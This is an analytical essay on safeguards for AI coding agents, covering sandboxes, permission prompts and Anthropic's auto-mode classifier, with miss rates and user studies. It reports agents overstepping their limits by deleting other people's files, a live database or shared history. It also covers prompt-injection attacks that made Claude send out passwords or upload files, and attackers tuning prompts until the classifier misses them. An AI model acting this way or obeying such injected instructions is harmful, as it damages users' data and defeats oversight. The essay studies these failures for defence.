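The unit's audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Whalen and colleagues reported no harm from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in sudden collapse fell by half. Such calls are rare on one unit, however, so a difference of a few patients could halve them. The project is good evidence that a hospital can remove most of its alarms quickly, but without a comparison unit it is fairly weak evidence that doing so saves lives.

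Other hospitals have made smaller gains. At Johns Hopkins, Graham and Cvach (2010) reported a 43 per cent fall in critical alarms on one unit after staff revised the default settings and learned to tailor them to each patient. This project had no control group either. Alarms are unlikely to have fallen so far by chance at either hospital, since the settings directly determine when a monitor sounds. The alarm counts do not show whether nurses answered the remaining alarms faster.

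### Sandboxes and the number of prompts

A sandbox reduces permission prompts in roughly the way that wider limits reduced heart alarms. If an agent can't reach anything valuable, it no longer needs to ask before running most commands.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project, but denies network access by default. With the same cut, the user in the earlier example would get 16 prompts an hour instead of 100. Reading them at 10 seconds each would take less than 3 minutes instead of 17.

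Each remaining prompt should also be more likely to involve a dangerous command. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and every dangerous one tries to leave the sandbox, 1 in 160 prompts would involve one. That is still a low positive predictive value, and it would be even lower if the agent does damage inside the project, where it needs no permission.

Anthropic gives no details of how it measured the 84 per cent, and the figure measures interruptions rather than accidents. It would be useful to know whether sandboxed users read the remaining prompts more carefully, and how many people turned the sandbox off because it blocked something they needed.

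A sandbox can stop a harmful action even when the model sees no reason to refuse it. In a February 2026 security exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One of the setup steps in the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the researchers tried the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the passwords 24 times. Because the request came from the employee, the model had nothing suspicious to notice. A sandbox that kept the password file out of reach or blocked the outgoing message would have stopped the theft every time.

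### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode for people who find both sandboxes and permission prompts too much trouble. Anthropic released a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made auto mode available to all Claude Code users in July.

In auto mode, reading files and editing the project go ahead without review, since the user can undo edits through version control. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides in two stages:

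1. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the action goes ahead.
2. If the filter objects, the model looks at the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent's explanations therefore can't get a bad command approved, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate scanner checks incoming text for such instructions and warns the agent.

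In March, Anthropic reported testing the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of them, and the two stages together 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also let more bad actions through. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, for example by deleting something without being asked, the filter missed 6.6 per cent and the full system missed 17 per cent.

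Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the fast filter alone would stop about 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and nearly 8,500 harmless ones, so about 1 block in 90 would be correct. The full system would stop 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so about 1 block in 6 would be correct. At these rates, Anthropic's choice of the full system lets through ten more dangerous actions but avoids about 8,100 false alarms. That may be a good trade, because false alarms wear down people's attention.

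A mistaken block also does less damage than the one in Philadelphia. The agent receives the classifier's reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17 per cent figure is rough because it represents only about 9 of 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hadn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

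Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who use bypass mode and arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

### Auto mode as the default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it already had the results of the experiment in which paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. It has since extended the default to every plan.

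It also had data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. The direction is encouraging, but people chose their own mode and may have given their agents different work. The share of serious cases would also be lower in auto mode if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems there, even if agents did just as much damage.

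Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic fixed the faults this exposed, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the improved version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

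The test in which all 720 prompt injection attempts failed is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears. In the same study, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time in bypass mode. The models already resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for it to improve.

Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, but this is only a correlation. Programmers who already relied heavily on agents had the most to gain from fewer interruptions, so they were probably quicker to adopt auto mode, and they may already have been submitting more code. The number of submissions also doesn't measure how much useful work they contain. A company could measure auto mode's effect by giving it to a random half of its teams for a few months.

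The new default doesn't automatically apply to the people who take the biggest risks. Users who had already chosen another starting mode keep it, although on most plans the software offers once to switch them. Someone who set up bypass mode in the spring can decline and keep using it. Only people who never changed the setting are switched automatically, and some of them were reading their prompts.

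Auto mode does address the risky habit of writing allow-rules broad enough to run any program. Claude Code ignores such rules in this mode, so users who wrote them now have a check they didn't have before.

### Limits that users leave unstated

A classifier can enforce only the limits it has been given. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

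On 128 such tasks, the checkers approved 54 to 93 per cent of the actions that went too far and blocked 10 to 37 per cent of the legitimate ones. There was no reliable sign that they could tell the two apart.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, such as only the user's files in the test area. They had the checkers judge the same actions again.

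| Checker | Overreach approved, original request | Overreach approved, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none of them attempted anything out of bounds in 384 runs.

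The original error rates look worse than they are. In 132 of the 143 cases of overreach, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read, so a person in the checker's place might have approved the action too. The samples were also small. Claude Code's checker was run three times on the same 24 actions and approved 13, 10 and then 16 of them. The researchers also chose tasks that left out important limits, and ordinary requests may omit such limits less often.

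Even so, a cautious checker ought to block a deletion when it can't tell who owns the files. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Giving Claude Code's checker a more capable model cut misses from 10 to 1 of the 24, but only because the model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on another set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating a limit in one sentence at the start of a task takes the user far less effort than answering 100 prompts, and it helps both the agent and the checker. But the user has to think of the limit in advance and remember to write it down.

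### Rules that people write for themselves

Another way to reduce interruptions is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this in the simulated day mentioned earlier (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). The participants were American adults from outside the software industry, so the results are only indirect evidence about experts.

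An imaginary assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. A third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

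| Method | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the AI reviewer was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

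The rules failed mainly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when asked later, they usually said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Every action involving private information was overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked all such actions without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so.

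Some of these approvals may have been sensible. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed and many would want. Nobody's money or messages were at stake. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger among the randomly assigned participants.

The AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, as auto mode does, it would have stopped all seven. It would also have stopped three of the 11 necessary actions, unless the assistant had found another way to do them. The designers of the Philadelphia drug alert faced the same choice, which is easier to make when a blocked agent can try again.

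### Taking more risk behind a safeguard

People who feel protected may hand over more dangerous work or stop watching the agent. Anthropic encourages this up to a point, saying that users can relax oversight of an agent kept within a tight boundary. That is reasonable if the boundary holds, and it is much of the appeal of the argument that bypass mode is acceptable inside a sandbox.

Most users could become much more careless with the classifier and still be safer than with manual approval. If they refuse 14 per cent of dangerous commands, as the paid testers did, 86 per cent get through. A classifier that blocks 89 per cent lets through 11 per cent. These users would be worse off with the classifier only if they gave their agents work that produced nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. But for a careful person who used to catch 90 per cent, the classifier is slightly worse even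 if nothing else changes.

These figures count commands, though, and the damage from each miss could also grow. A user who trusts auto mode may give an agent access to a live database for the first time, where a single miss does more damage than a hundred in a test folder. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a company's live database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, by Wang and colleagues, attributes the deletion to a sandbox configured so broadly that the agent could write to live systems during development work.

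There is little direct evidence on how much people relax. In Yan's experiment, participants who had written rules approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent for those who decided on each action individually. Perhaps having rules made them feel that the dangerous decisions were already settled. But people with a "never" rule weren't asked, so the answers came from the less cautious ones, and Yan warns that the comparison can't show why approvals were higher. All groups said they felt in control, including the one that blocked least.

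An invisible safeguard could make this worse. Wang and colleagues argue that people can't judge how far to trust a check they never see. An auto mode user sees an agent finish hundreds of jobs, but doesn't know whether the classifier stopped any dangerous actions or the agent never attempted any. A monthly summary of blocked actions might help, if users didn't take it as proof that the classifier had caught every dangerous action.

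### When everyone has the same fault

Shared defaults also carry a risk, because a flaw in a popular agent's safeguards exposes everyone who relies on them, whereas one inattentive user mainly endangers their own work.

Anthropic's own products have had several such flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three cases in which Claude Code ran instructions from a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust it. Claude Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the program needs them. An attacker could hide instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account in a file, and the agent would upload the user's files to that account even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic concluded that the parts it had built itself were weaker than the standard components around them.

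Suppose 100,000 people encounter the same attack. If they pay as little attention as the testers, about 86,000 will approve it. A shared classifier will usually stop the attack for nearly everyone. If a flaw makes it miss the attack, all 100,000 people will be exposed, which is only slightly worse than relying on inattentive people.

The weakness in that argument is that anyone can install Claude Code, try variations of an attack until one gets past the classifier, and then use it on everybody else. We can learn little from the 89 per cent figure about an attacker who does this, which is one reason Willison (2026) prefers to limit what agents can reach. Sandboxes also have flaws that are shared across users, but an attacker who fools the classifier still has to find a flaw in the sandbox.

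A central default is at least easier to repair. Anthropic fixed the faults it describes without needing each user to notice them. According to its documentation, it can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, which returns sessions to manual approval. If the classifier fails to return a decision, the action doesn't run. Users depend on how quickly the company finds and admits a problem, but it would be much harder to change the habits of a million people who had each stopped reading their approval prompts.
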